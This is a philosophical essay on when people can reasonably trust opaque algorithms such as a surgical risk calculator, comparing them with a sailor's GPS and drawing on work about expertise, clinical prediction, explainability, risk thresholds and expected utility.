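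The sailor may know none of this. She trusts the company that made her receiver, the company trusts the engineers who run the satellites, and the engineers trust the physics. Before the first satellite went up in 1977, there was some doubt about the size of the correction, and even about whether the clocks would run fast or slow, so the engineers built in a correction they could adjust. They then measured the clock's rate in orbit for three weeks, and the result was within 1 percent of the prediction. The chain of trust therefore ends with people who had the evidence, as Hardwig requires.

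The sailor also has her own grounds for trusting the receiver, though he pays less attention to them. On clear days she has seen that the position the receiver gives agrees with the buoys and lighthouses on her chart, which she could notice without knowing any physics.

A patient could have both sorts of grounds for trusting the surgery calculator. The hospital could tell her who tested the program and on which patients, and whether its past estimates have matched the hospital's records. If they have, her trust in the program would have much the same structure as the sailor's trust in the receiver. (Physicists can also explain why the clocks need correcting, whereas nobody may be able to explain a learned model's estimate. How much that matters is the subject of the next section.)

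### The division of deliberative labour

Hardwig writes about what people should believe, but the sailor also has to steer. Ferreira extends the comparison to action with what he calls a division of deliberative labour, in which different participants do different parts of the thinking behind a decision, and those who act on the result need not be able to reproduce it. For example, union members decide by ballot whether to strike, and one court may accept another's ruling without examining its reasoning, sometimes because its judges feel they lack the expertise.

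He separates two kinds of knowledge about an instruction. First-order knowledge is what a person needs to carry it out. If someone asks her to close the door, she has to know which door, and that it counts as closed when the latch catches. Higher-order knowledge is about the instruction itself, including the reasons for it. Someone who closes a door against a draught and then opens a window has followed the instruction without understanding the reason for it.

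A person with both kinds of knowledge is capable of "knowing conformity," which means following guidance while grasping what justifies it. A person with just first-order knowledge is capable only of "mere conformity." Ferreira thinks everyone who follows the most complex algorithms is a mere conformer.

To explain how people can reliably succeed at something without knowing why they are doing it, he proposes the alternative method model, on which there is often more than one way to reach the same result and only one of them has to include the justification. He illustrates the model's four parts with a child near a hot stove and a bank manager with a loan application.

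| | Hot stove | Business loan |
|---|---|---|
| The practice | Staying safe in the kitchen | Bank lending to businesses |
| The target end | The child does not get burnt | Loans go to businesses that are likely to repay |
| The privileged method, which captures why the end is worth reaching | Avoid the stove because it burns skin | Judge whether the applicant's prospects make the loan worthwhile for both sides |
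| The alternative method | Avoid the stove because her parents said so | Follow a program that compares the application with past loans |

The obedient child responds only to her parents, but she avoids burns because they respond to the heat. "My parents told me to" would be a poor reason if they gave orders at random. The bank manager is in a similar position, and Ferreira does not require even the program to use the privileged method. It can simply detect similarities between applications, as long as it sorts them correctly often enough for the bank to keep lending.

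He adds that the alternative method must succeed systematically, not by accident, and must not undermine the end in some other way. It also doesn't help when the goal is understanding. A medical student who copies the calculator's answers may get every case right without learning what her teachers wanted her to learn.

### What a ban on mere conformity would cost

Ferreira defends mere conformity by considering what would happen if it were banned. If people could act only on guidance they understood, they could reach only the ends that their own understanding allowed. If they may also follow a process they don't understand, and it works, they can reach other ends too. If it doesn't work, they fail, but they had no better way to succeed. A ban would therefore take away ends that people could otherwise have reached and give them nothing in return. In the sailor's case, anyone who could not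 work out the clock correction would have to stay in harbour. Ferreira also points out that a ban would exclude learners, since nobody starts with a full understanding of anything.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim about processes that don't work. A sailor with a faulty receiver might steer confidently onto the rocks, when without one he might have waited for the fog to lift. Ferreira answers such objections by saying that the reverse is just as easy to imagine, since doing nothing has consequences too and people can reform a flawed process once it exists. This is fair, but it shows only that either situation could be worse. To conclude that a ban has no compensating benefit, he would need to show that following a bad process is never worse than having none.

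The argument also assumes that people who reject guidance they don't understand must do without guidance. But a bank could replace its learned model with a points formula that the manager can follow from start to finish, and it might lose very little accuracy. So the argument seems strong against a general ban on guidance people don't understand, which would prevent most people from taking medicine, but weaker against a rule that excludes one particular program.

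Ferreira openly assumes that the process works and that its end is worthwhile, and he believes that an inscrutable process can be judged only by its results. He also calls mere conformity second-best, because people who do not understand their guidance are bad at extrapolating from it. For example, a bank manager may notice that the program takes customer reviews into account. If he doesn't know how much they count, he can't apply that observation to a case the program has not assessed. If he wrongly believes that they decide the matter, he may lend to a popular café that cannot pay its rent.

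Programs can extrapolate badly too. Ferreira mentions skin-cancer programs that associated cancer with a ruler in the photograph, because doctors more often place rulers next to lesions that turn out to be cancerous. A program like this could do well in testing and then fail at a clinic where nobody uses rulers, and a doctor who was merely conforming would not know why.

### How often formulas beat experts

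The argument depends on processes that work, so it matters how well they work. Researchers have compared formulas with experts for about a century, mostly on predictions about people. Recht (2025) retells this history in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would offend again. He gave each man one point for each favourable answer on 21 factors, such as his age and whether he had held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess then compared his method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. With a cut-off of ten points, his method was correct for 86 percent of the men it classed as unlikely to violate parole and 51 percent of those it classed as likely to. The first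 psychiatrist was correct for 85 and 30 percent, and the second for 80 and 51 percent, although both could label a man "uncertain" and Burgess's method had to classify everyone.

Meehl, who imagined the professor with the broken leg, asked more generally in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* whether a formula or an expert predicts better when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes. He discussed about a dozen more studies and found that the formulas were seldom worse than the experts and often much better. He did not extend this finding to open-ended questions, for which he thought clinical expertise was indispensable.

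*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians, and they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Recht, mechanical methods were better by at least about five percentage points in 46 percent of the comparisons, roughly level with clinicians in 48 percent, and substantially worse in fewer than 6 percent.

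Part of the explanation may be that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it, which is how Kuncel (2013) summarises earlier reviews. For example, a nurse may be the first to notice that a patient seems confused, but a formula is better for working out how much weight to give the confusion. This suggests having people collect the information and using formulas to combine it.

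Recht's more basic explanation is that the scoring favours formulas. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 10 of them will come to serious harm. Nobody can tell the 10 from the 90 using the records alone. The most accurate prediction is "no harm" for everybody, which is right 90 times. A doctor who intuitively picks 20 patients as likely to be harmed can expect to be right about 2 of those and 72 of the other 80, or 74 in total. Once everyone agrees to use the same data and to score predictions by their average success, a good statistical rule is very hard to beat as long as the future resembles the past, and the doctor's best chance is to know something that isn't in the record.

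The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected to this way of thinking in 1942. He wrote that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so, because the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave what seems the right answer to a similar complaint in medicine. If patients were too different from one another to be counted together, doctors could not learn from their earlier patients either. But Allport's point reveals a difference between the sailor and the patient. The sailor will find out that her receiver is badly wrong when her boat hits something. If the calculator puts a patient's risk at 4 percent and she comes to harm, the estimate may still have been right, and only the records of many patients could show that it was wrong.

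The older evidence on how well people and tools predict offending also has weaknesses. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two thirds of the studies in earlier reviews dated from the 1980s or before, and that 89 percent had serious methodological limitations. Many used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for expert judgement. A later meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), included only direct comparisons and followed a plan registered in advance. It covered 31 studies and 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgement did, even after the researchers accounted for the risk of bias.

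A tool can be more accurate than an expert and still be wrong much of the time. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal* reports that, on average, only 41 percent of people classed as high risk by violence prediction tools went on to commit a violent offence, although 91 percent of low-risk classifications were correct. A court that detained everyone classed as high risk would mostly detain people who would not have been violent.

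In medicine the results are less favourable to formulas. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with statistical models at predicting patients' outcomes. One measure was discrimination, the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk score than one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5. The models had a median of 0.73 and the clinicians 0.71. Of 124 individual comparisons, 58 found no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians. The models were better at calibration, which is how closely estimated risks match actual rates, so that about 4 percent of patients given a 4 percent risk have the outcome. But only four studies compared the two on calibration, and 39 of the 41 had a high risk of bias.

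Both measures matter for the surgery calculator. A surgeon deciding which patients to see first mainly needs good discrimination. An insurer that refuses to pay for anyone below 5 percent needs good calibration, because a program could rank every patient correctly and still put most of them on the wrong side of that line. The general record of formulas is a reason to test this one, but not to trust it untested. The sailor compared her own receiver with the buoys instead of relying on the general record of electronics.

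### What the sailor keeps

If the comparison with science is right, agency does not require people to do all their own reasoning. The sailor decides where to go and when to leave, and the receiver lets her reach harbours she could not otherwise enter safely. Ferreira describes processes like this as scaffolds for agency. Hardwig, by contrast, says that dependence on experts undermines intellectual autonomy and threatens values such as responsibility and democracy. But by intellectual autonomy he means being the final judge of one's own beliefs, which autonomy in the wider sense does not require. A sailor who reflected on her receiver would probably endorse using it.

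Relying on a receiver would be more worrying if, for example, its maker quietly directed boats towards marinas that pay a commission. The positions would still be accurate, and the sailor would understand the physics no worse than before, but someone else would have partly chosen where she is going.

Or suppose that she bought it because it looked expensive and has never compared it with anything. If it works, she gets home, but she would have followed a broken one just as readily. Ferreira's stove example could mislead here. The child who obeys her parents shows that mere conformity can succeed, but a small child has not chosen her parents on good grounds and is not a model of self-government. An adult who follows a program should have better reasons, though these can concern the program's record and the people who tested it, as Hardwig's account allows.

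It also matters whether she can stop relying on the device. A boat whose autopilot would not let her take the wheel would take away some of her control, however accurate it was. Being able to stop also depends partly on knowledge. Bad extrapolation is dangerous here because a sailor who does not know that the receiver needs a clear view of the sky may go on trusting it beneath a cliff. Yet she doesn't have to learn relativity to protect herself. If her depth sounder shows three metres where the chart shows thirty, she can slow down without knowing which instrument is wrong. A second opinion from a surgeon who has not seen the calculator's estimate could similarly alert a patient to a possible error.

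The patient who consults the calculator herself can therefore be in the sailor's position, if she wants what it is meant to help her achieve, has some evidence that it works and can disregard it. The doctor whose hospital instructs her to follow it may want the same thing and have excellent evidence that it is accurate, but she can't stop following it. People trust relativity on other people's word too, but a physicist who comes to doubt it can look for a better theory, and a sailor who distrusts her receiver can turn it off and wait for the fog to clear.

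## Can an algorithm that nobody can explain earn the trust a theory earns?

The sailor who steers by satellite has never checked relativity, but many physicists have tried to prove it wrong, and her trust draws on their work even if she doesn't know about it. A patient who trusts the surgery calculator may have no comparable testing to rely on. The program could be new and tested only by its maker. If it is a learned model, there may be no specialist who can explain why it put her risk at 4 percent. How much this matters depends on what makes it reasonable to trust a theory.

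### What outsiders have to go on

In a 2001 essay on which experts to trust, the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a listener who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the question herself. He thought she still had five kinds of evidence: how well each expert answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree with each, their qualifications, what each stands to gain, and their past records. Records are especially useful because outsiders can sometimes check them. For example, someone who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Goldman was more cautious about counting how many experts agree, because followers who would repeat anything their guru said add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

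The historian Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on the scientific community. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she argues that no single method guarantees the truth and that individual scientists are often biased. In her view, a claim deserves trust when a diverse group of specialists has criticised it for a long time and most of them have accepted it. Diversity matters because people with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same things.

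Relativity does well by these standards. Einstein published his equations, so anyone with the training could look for a mistake. During an eclipse in 1919, British astronomers tested his prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and others have since repeated the measurement with better instruments. A physicist who refuted the theory would become famous, which gives rivals a reason to try. The theory also correctly predicts things as different as the orbit of Mercury and the rate of clocks on satellites, and physicists have a fair idea of where it should fail, such as at the centre of a black hole. A layperson can find out most of this without studying physics.

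### Two risk scores and one list

Suppose two hospitals use different versions of the surgery calculator. One version is a points formula published in a medical journal, and the other comes from a company that keeps its method secret.

| Ground of trust | Published score | Proprietary score |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods | Anyone can read the formula and how its authors chose the points | The company describes it in a brochure |
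| Replication | Teams in four countries have tested it on their own patients | The company reports its own test |
| Rivals with reasons to find errors | Researchers can build careers on a better score | Competitors cannot examine it, and the contract may forbid customers to publish results |
| Success across many uses | Its record covers large and small hospitals | Its customers may know, but they have not pooled their records |
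| Stated domain | Adults with aneurysms below a certain size | "Suitable for all patients" |

The proprietary score might still be the more accurate of the two, but the patient's only evidence for that is the claim of a seller who benefits if she believes it.

This holds whether or not anyone can explain the score, since the company's secret might be a short points formula. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, distinguish several sources of opacity. Users may lack technical knowledge, or a company or government may conceal how a system works. Most fundamentally, the mathematics of machine learning may not fit the way humans reason. Training would help users who lack knowledge, and publication would end the concealment, but neither would make millions of weights intelligible.

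The harder case is a learned model whose makers have published everything. It could meet most of the conditions on the list, though many models have not. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, observed that other researchers found machine-learning results hard to reproduce, that the field had no standard measures of performance, and that developers had no duty to publish their failures. They called these "childhood diseases" and assumed for the sake of argument that the field would outgrow them. Even then, opacity would make a model harder for rivals to challenge. A physicist who doubts a derivation can look for the faulty step, but someone who doubts a learned model has no step to dispute and must look for errors by testing one case after another.

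### How a ruler became a sign of cancer

The skin-cancer programs that Ferreira mentions, which treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, show how an error can survive this sort of checking. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test photographs show cancer, and doctors placed a ruler next to 160 of the cancers and 160 of the 800 harmless lesions. A program that responded only to rulers would be right about 160 cancers and 640 harmless lesions, or 80 percent of the photographs.

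Now suppose a clinic with the same mix of patients never uses rulers. The program finds no cancer in anyone. It is right about all 800 harmless lesions and misses all 200 cancers, so its accuracy is still 80 percent. A manager who watched only that figure would see no change. The developers might have kept some photographs back for a final test, as they usually do, but that wouldn't have helped if those photographs came from the same doctors. (A real program would also respond to the lesions themselves, so it would miss fewer cancers, and the error would be harder to spot.)

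Anyone reading a points formula could see a line that gave three points for a ruler, but with a learned model, someone has to suspect the ruler before they can check by covering it up and running the photograph again. Testing can also expose the problem if the testers use clinics with different habits and count missed cancers separately. Errors in an opaque model can therefore still be found, but finding them depends more on luck and on someone's willingness to pay for tests at other clinics.

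Such tests matter because models can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with disease. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 papers, describes a model for detecting eye damage from diabetes that did better than specialists during its training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. The staff there could see that something was wrong, but a program that responds to rulers gives no such warning, because its answers always look normal.

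### London's argument from aspirin

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics of opaque models hold them to a standard that medicine does not meet. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, his examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which has steadied patients' moods for half a century although the reason remains uncertain. Doctors trust these drugs because they work, and London thinks a model can earn trust in the same way. He thinks that where theories are weak, careful testing is a better guide than a good explanation.

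The history of breast surgery supports London's argument. For decades, surgeons removed as much tissue as they could, on the plausible theory that this would leave less cancer behind to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Every surgeon could explain the old treatment, and the explanation helped keep it in use. London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of some offsetting benefit.

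But a test has to match the model's use. Blackman and Veerapen discuss a well-known case in which a model predicted that pneumonia was less dangerous for people with asthma. Fewer asthmatic patients had died because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. London replies that the model was right about who was likely to die under standard care, and that it would go wrong only if someone used it to decide who needed care most.

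The surgery calculator could mislead in the same way. Suppose a hospital has always closely monitored patients with a family history of aneurysms and operated at the first sign of growth. The patients in this group who never had surgery are mostly people whose aneurysms did not grow. A learned model could therefore predict that patients with a family history have a lower risk without surgery, and a test on the hospital's records would confirm it. But a patient sent home without monitoring on this advice might be in serious danger.

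London would test the calculator for exactly the decision it is meant to guide. That is right, but somebody has to realise which test is missing. A doctor who saw a formula subtract points for family history would know at once that something was odd, because she knows that aneurysms run in families. So even an incomplete theory can help her decide which results to distrust, but only if she can see what the program is doing.

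### What a doctor knows about lithium

The papers that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed reach no consensus about whether medical programs must be explainable, and show no trend towards one. One critic they quote argues that the comparison with lithium fails. A psychiatrist may not know how lithium works, but she knows she is prescribing it because this patient has unstable moods and resembles the people in the trials. If the trials had included hardly anyone of his age or ethnicity, she could decide against it. With an opaque model, she would not know which facts about him had affected the output.

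Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare him with the people in the model's training data in the same way. This seems correct, but the comparison only lets her find out whether the model has been tried on people like him, not which of his characteristics produced the result.

Bjerring and Busch argue that a black box, their term for a system whose outputs nobody can explain, differs from a new blood test, which a family doctor may not understand but some specialist does. They imagine a patient, Mary, whose doctor consults a highly accurate network about her risk of an aggressive breast cancer. The network puts her risk at 92 percent. When she asks why it is so high, he can't tell her. In another version, the network recommends removing both breasts and rates the treatment she would much prefer as unlikely to succeed. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment, but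 he can't explain why the network rated her preferred one so poorly. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make an informed decision, and that her doctor cannot treat her as a partner in it.

Bjerring and Busch accept that nobody can explain how some drugs work either. They reply that a doctor can still tell a patient how the researchers tested the drug, who took part in the trials and how large the effect was, but that such information may not be available for a black-box network. The network might be relying on some mixture of education, distance to work, coffee, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

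But this contrast looks too strong. If researchers have tested the network properly, Mary's doctor can tell her how many women took part, how closely they resembled her, and how many of those with an estimate near 92 percent developed the cancer. He would have much the same information about a drug. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often diagnose a condition as idiopathic, meaning it has no known cause, and nobody concludes that these patients can't consent to treatment.

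Mary has no way to question her own result. If she knew that the estimate depended heavily on an old biopsy, she could check that the biopsy was hers. Knowing that it depended on coffee would help less, since giving up coffee might make no difference to her health. She can weigh a 92 percent risk against the side effects of surgery, and to that extent she can still decide for herself, but she has to take the 92 percent figure as given.

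Learned models also differ from lithium in that a drug trial tests one treatment, while a test of a model averages over many different verdicts. Suppose the surgery calculator is right about 850 of 1,000 test patients. It might be right about 792 of the 900 with ordinary aneurysms, or 88 percent, but only 58 of the 100 with an inherited disorder of the arteries. A patient with the disorder who heard "85 percent" would be relying on a record drawn mostly from patients without it. Drugs also work better for some patients than others, so the difference is one of degree, though probably a large one. A paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote argues that a model's trial results transfer less reliably to new places than a drug's do, and sometimes fail to hold even at another hospital in the same city.

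### Whether the most accurate program helps patients most

Hatherley and colleagues accept that medicine uses many treatments nobody can explain, and they do not want to ban opaque models. They object that London is too quick to infer benefit from accuracy. A program helps a patient only if a clinician uses its output sensibly, and people tend to reject programs they find opaque, even accurate ones.

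A simple program could do more good than a more accurate but opaque one if doctors follow it more often, as some invented figures show. A doctor is right in 70 percent of cases by herself. An opaque program is right in 90 percent, but she trusts it so little that she follows it only half the time, at random, so she is right in 80 percent. If she had a simpler program that was right in 85 percent and followed it nine times out of ten, she would be right in 83.5 percent.

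This is a good reason for a hospital to buy the simpler program, but it is a weaker reply to London than it looks, because it depends on a habit of the doctor's that might change. If she learned to follow the opaque program as readily as the simple one, she would be right in 88 percent of cases and the simpler program's advantage would disappear. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that some clinicians want to reach the verdict themselves. Pathologists in one study wanted a program only to draw their attention to suspicious parts of an image, which they would then interpret. For that purpose, knowing why the program picked out an area may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

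The choice may also be less stark than London supposes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, argues that simple models often match complex ones, especially on data with naturally meaningful features. The surgery calculator uses such features, including age, blood pressure and the size of the aneurysm. Blackman and Veerapen respond that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best overall.

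That is true, but developers have limited data, so they use the best model they can find rather than the best possible one. Requiring the model to make sense to doctors may stop them from choosing one that has learned to rely on rulers. Blackman and Veerapen note that developers can guard against such mistakes by testing on data they held back, but as the ruler example shows, this fails when the held-back data have the same flaw. Rudin proposes that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless they can show that no interpretable model does as well, which seems a fair demand for the surgery calculator.

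Another option is to keep the opaque model and add a second program that explains its outputs, for instance by highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced them most. This might well have exposed the ruler. But Hatherley and colleagues stress that such explanations only approximate what the model does and may be wrong. They also distinguish explaining a verdict from justifying it. If a doctor thinks a shadow on a scan is harmless, highlighting the shadow shows her what influenced the model's verdict but gives her no reason to change her mind.

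### Can a program be an expert?

People who trust an expert usually assume that she understands her subject. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and abilities that expertise requires. Their argument uses virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities of the knower. They therefore reject the idea that accuracy alone obliges people to rely on a system. But they think a person who uses one skilfully can form a "hybrid" with it that counts as both an expert and an authority.

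Reliabilists disagree about what trust requires. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain why the process works. A standard example is the worker who sorts day-old chicks by sex with great accuracy and has no idea how he does it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this view to computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

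- verification and validation, which broadly means checking that the program carries out its calculations correctly and that the results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which examines whether the results hold up when the assumptions change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the knowledge of experts in the field

*Beyond transparency* (2025) later develops the same approach for algorithms in general. Lange similarly bases the authority of AI systems on their demonstrated reliability rather than on understanding.

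Part of this dispute is about words. The sailor can trust her receiver without calling it an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make a similar point in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They say that comparing AI with human experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

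The remaining disagreement is about who has to understand what. Reliabilists allow a patient to trust a program whose workings nobody understands, but Durán and Formanek still count expert knowledge among their evidence, since someone has to judge whether the tests were good. Ferrario and colleagues want the person who uses the program to have the relevant understanding. A surgeon who knows which patients the program was tested on and notices when a result makes no medical sense might form the kind of hybrid they have in mind. A doctor who can override the program but has only four minutes per patient probably wouldn't, even though the program is equally accurate for both.

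### What a theory offers before the tests

The patient cannot follow the calculator, but that does not distinguish it from science, because the sailor cannot follow relativity either. Most of the other differences are matters of degree. A company can publish its method, independent teams can repeat its tests, and hospitals can report results for small groups of patients separately. Drugs and older scientific instruments also vary in how well they meet these demands.

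In one respect, a theory does seem to differ in kind from a record of past success, because it can give people grounds for trust in conditions that no one has tried. Physicists could use relativity to calculate how fast a caesium clock would run in the orbit of the sailor's satellites before a test satellite carried one there in 1977. A record of past success can't provide such grounds by itself, because someone first has to judge whether the new conditions resemble the old ones. If surgeons began to use a new kind of implant, the calculator's record would not show whether its estimates still held, but a specialist who understood why aneurysms rupture could at least make an informed guess.

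The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports an argument by Pierce and colleagues that an algorithm's accuracy is enough to justify a clinical decision today. On their view, the best reason to want a scientific explanation is that it may improve future care.

But science also relies on things that people have tested but cannot explain, such as lithium. A patient can reasonably trust a well-tested calculator as she would trust lithium, for the uses that independent researchers have tested and as long as someone watches for changes in how people use it. The insurer that refuses to pay below 5 percent has made such a change. Doctors who want operations for their patients may respond by recording measurements a little generously, and nobody can tell from the calculator's old record how accurate it is with measurements recorded that way.

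## Whose values does the output carry?

The sailor's receiver shows her where she is, and she decides where to go. The surgery calculator both estimates a patient's risk and recommends what to do. Its estimate of 4 percent is a factual claim, but its recommendation against operating also depends on a judgment about how bad a needless operation is compared with a missed one. So even a patient with excellent grounds to trust the estimate can ask who made that judgment and whether she would have made it differently.

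### How a risk becomes a recommendation

Suppose a patient's risk of serious harm without an operation is p. If she has the operation, there is a chance of 1 − p that she didn't need it, and a needless operation costs her C in pain, lost time and possible complications. If she waits, there is a chance of p that she needed it, and missing it costs her L. Her expected costs are:

- (1 − p) × C if she has the operation
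- p × L if she waits

The operation is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so she should have the operation when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose two patients each have a risk of 15 percent. One has young children and dreads a sudden rupture, so a missed operation is nine times as bad for her as a needless one. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, and she should have the operation. The other is a violinist whose career could end if surgery left her with a slight tremor. For her, a missed operation is only three times as bad as a needless one, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent, and she should wait. A calculator with a single threshold will recommend surgery for both women if the threshold is below 15 percent and waiting if it is above. Either way, one of them gets a recommendation that fits the other's values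 instead of her own, even though both risk estimates are correct.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in the 1970s. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one and orders the test in between.

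*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment. When the risk is that of the event the treatment should prevent, the threshold is the chance that treatment causes harm, multiplied by the patient's weight for that harm and divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. Suppose the operation causes a major complication in 4 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of ruptures. A patient who thinks a complication is as bad as a rupture has a threshold of 0.04/0.8, or 5 percent, so if her risk of rupture is 4 percent, she should wait. If she thinks a complication is half as bad, her threshold falls to 2.5 percent and she should have the operation.

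### Where built-in thresholds come from

Developers can choose C and L without noticing. If they set the threshold to minimize the program's total number of mistakes, they treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. For an accurately calibrated program, that threshold is 50 percent, so a patient with a 45 percent risk of serious harm would be told to wait. The track-record argument for always following the calculator has the same weakness, since it relies on a count in which every right answer has equal weight.

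In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give the real example of ADNEX, a program that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They assume that severe illness or death follows in 95 percent of missed cancers, 15 percent of detected ones and 5 percent of needless operations. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers that rate by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points. L is 80 rather than 95 because some patients with detected cancers also become severely ill or die. The threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 percent.

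| Threshold | Cancers detected | Benign tumours wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent, from the assumed costs | 98 percent | 39 percent |
| 31 percent, which gave the fewest errors in their data | 88 percent | 15 percent |
| 50 percent | 76 percent | 10 percent |

The estimates are the same in all three rows. But a hospital that moved from the first threshold to the second would miss ten more cancers in every hundred, and it could truthfully say it had made fewer errors.

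A shared threshold is sometimes sensible. Wynants and colleagues accept that emergencies leave little time for discussion, and some patients would rather not think about probabilities. Doctors who don't use a program also have thresholds, which they may never have put into words and which often differ from their patients'. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI offers a chance to make such values explicit. That is plausible if the program shows its threshold, because a patient can dispute a number more easily than a surgeon's habits, but less so if it shows only "surgery not recommended".

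A large language model, which answers questions in ordinary text, may have no threshold to print. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) discuss a short 14-year-old boy with no known medical reason for his height, who might gain a couple of centimetres from growth hormone. They instructed GPT-4 to consider his case as his doctor, as his insurer and as his parents, to show how a user can steer it towards one party's values. Without such an instruction, the answer depends on the model's training, in which people rank sample answers. About 40 contractors did this work for an earlier model, InstructGPT. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, considers this feedback a deeper ethical issue than biased data because it teaches a system whose perspective to put first.

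### Utilities from a person's own preferences

Expected utility theory seems to avoid this problem because the scores it uses can come from the patient herself. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such scores from a person's preferences.

Suppose the best outcome for a patient is staying well without surgery, which scores 100, and the worst is death, which scores 0. To score an ordinary recovery from surgery, she compares it with a gamble that leaves her well without surgery if she wins and kills her if she loses. She would take the gamble if her chance of winning were 99.9 percent and refuse it at 90 percent. If she finds the two equally good at 98 percent, recovery scores 98. Doctors call this method the standard gamble, and it can give very different results from a simple rating.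 She might rate recovery at 90 out of 100, meaning "nearly as good", but a utility of 90 would mean she would accept a 10 percent risk of death to avoid a few weeks in bed.

Suppose a patient scores surgery without complications at 98, surgery with complications at 60, waiting without serious harm at 100, and waiting with serious harm at 20. If surgery has a 5 percent chance of complications, its expected score is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1. If waiting has a 4 percent chance of serious harm, its expected score is 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 96.8, so she should wait. Another patient might fear complications less and score surgery with complications at 80. The expected score for surgery would then be 97.1, so that patient should have surgery.

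Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such totals always match a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions, which textbooks usually state as four:

- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
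- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to one that is identical except that it might give her B.

Independence lets her replace each outcome with the gamble she finds equally good. Surgery then becomes a 96.1 percent chance of the best outcome and waiting becomes a 96.8 percent chance of it, with death otherwise in both cases. The last step is to prefer the option with the larger chance, which is waiting.

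This procedure has a better claim to respect autonomy than any other formal procedure. If the patient stands by her answers and the four conditions, she has reason to accept the result, even if it surprises her. She still depends on the calculator for the 4 percent, as the sailor depends on her receiver, but the values are her own, so following the procedure could count as governing herself.

In practice, the values often come from people other than the patient. Yu and colleagues note that people's answers depend on how the question is framed, and that questioning every patient takes a long time. Analysts therefore commonly use average scores from population surveys. The calculation is the same with either set of scores, but a violinist whose program uses the average score for a slight tremor is following other people's preferences.

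### When a person doesn't fit the conditions

Completeness is the first condition that a person's preferences may fail to meet. A patient may be sure that she would accept a 0.1 percent risk of death to avoid a permanent tremor and would refuse a 10 percent risk, but have no view about 2 percent. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the theory's conditions and showed how to do without it.

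When a patient's preferences are incomplete, a calculator can use every set of scores consistent with them and make a recommendation only when all the sets agree. Suppose she is sure that a missed operation is between three and nine times as bad for her as a needless one. Her threshold for surgery is then between 10 and 25 percent. The calculator can recommend waiting if her risk is 4 percent and surgery if it is 40 percent, but at 15 percent it should report that her preferences don't determine the choice, because any recommendation would depend on someone else's preferences.

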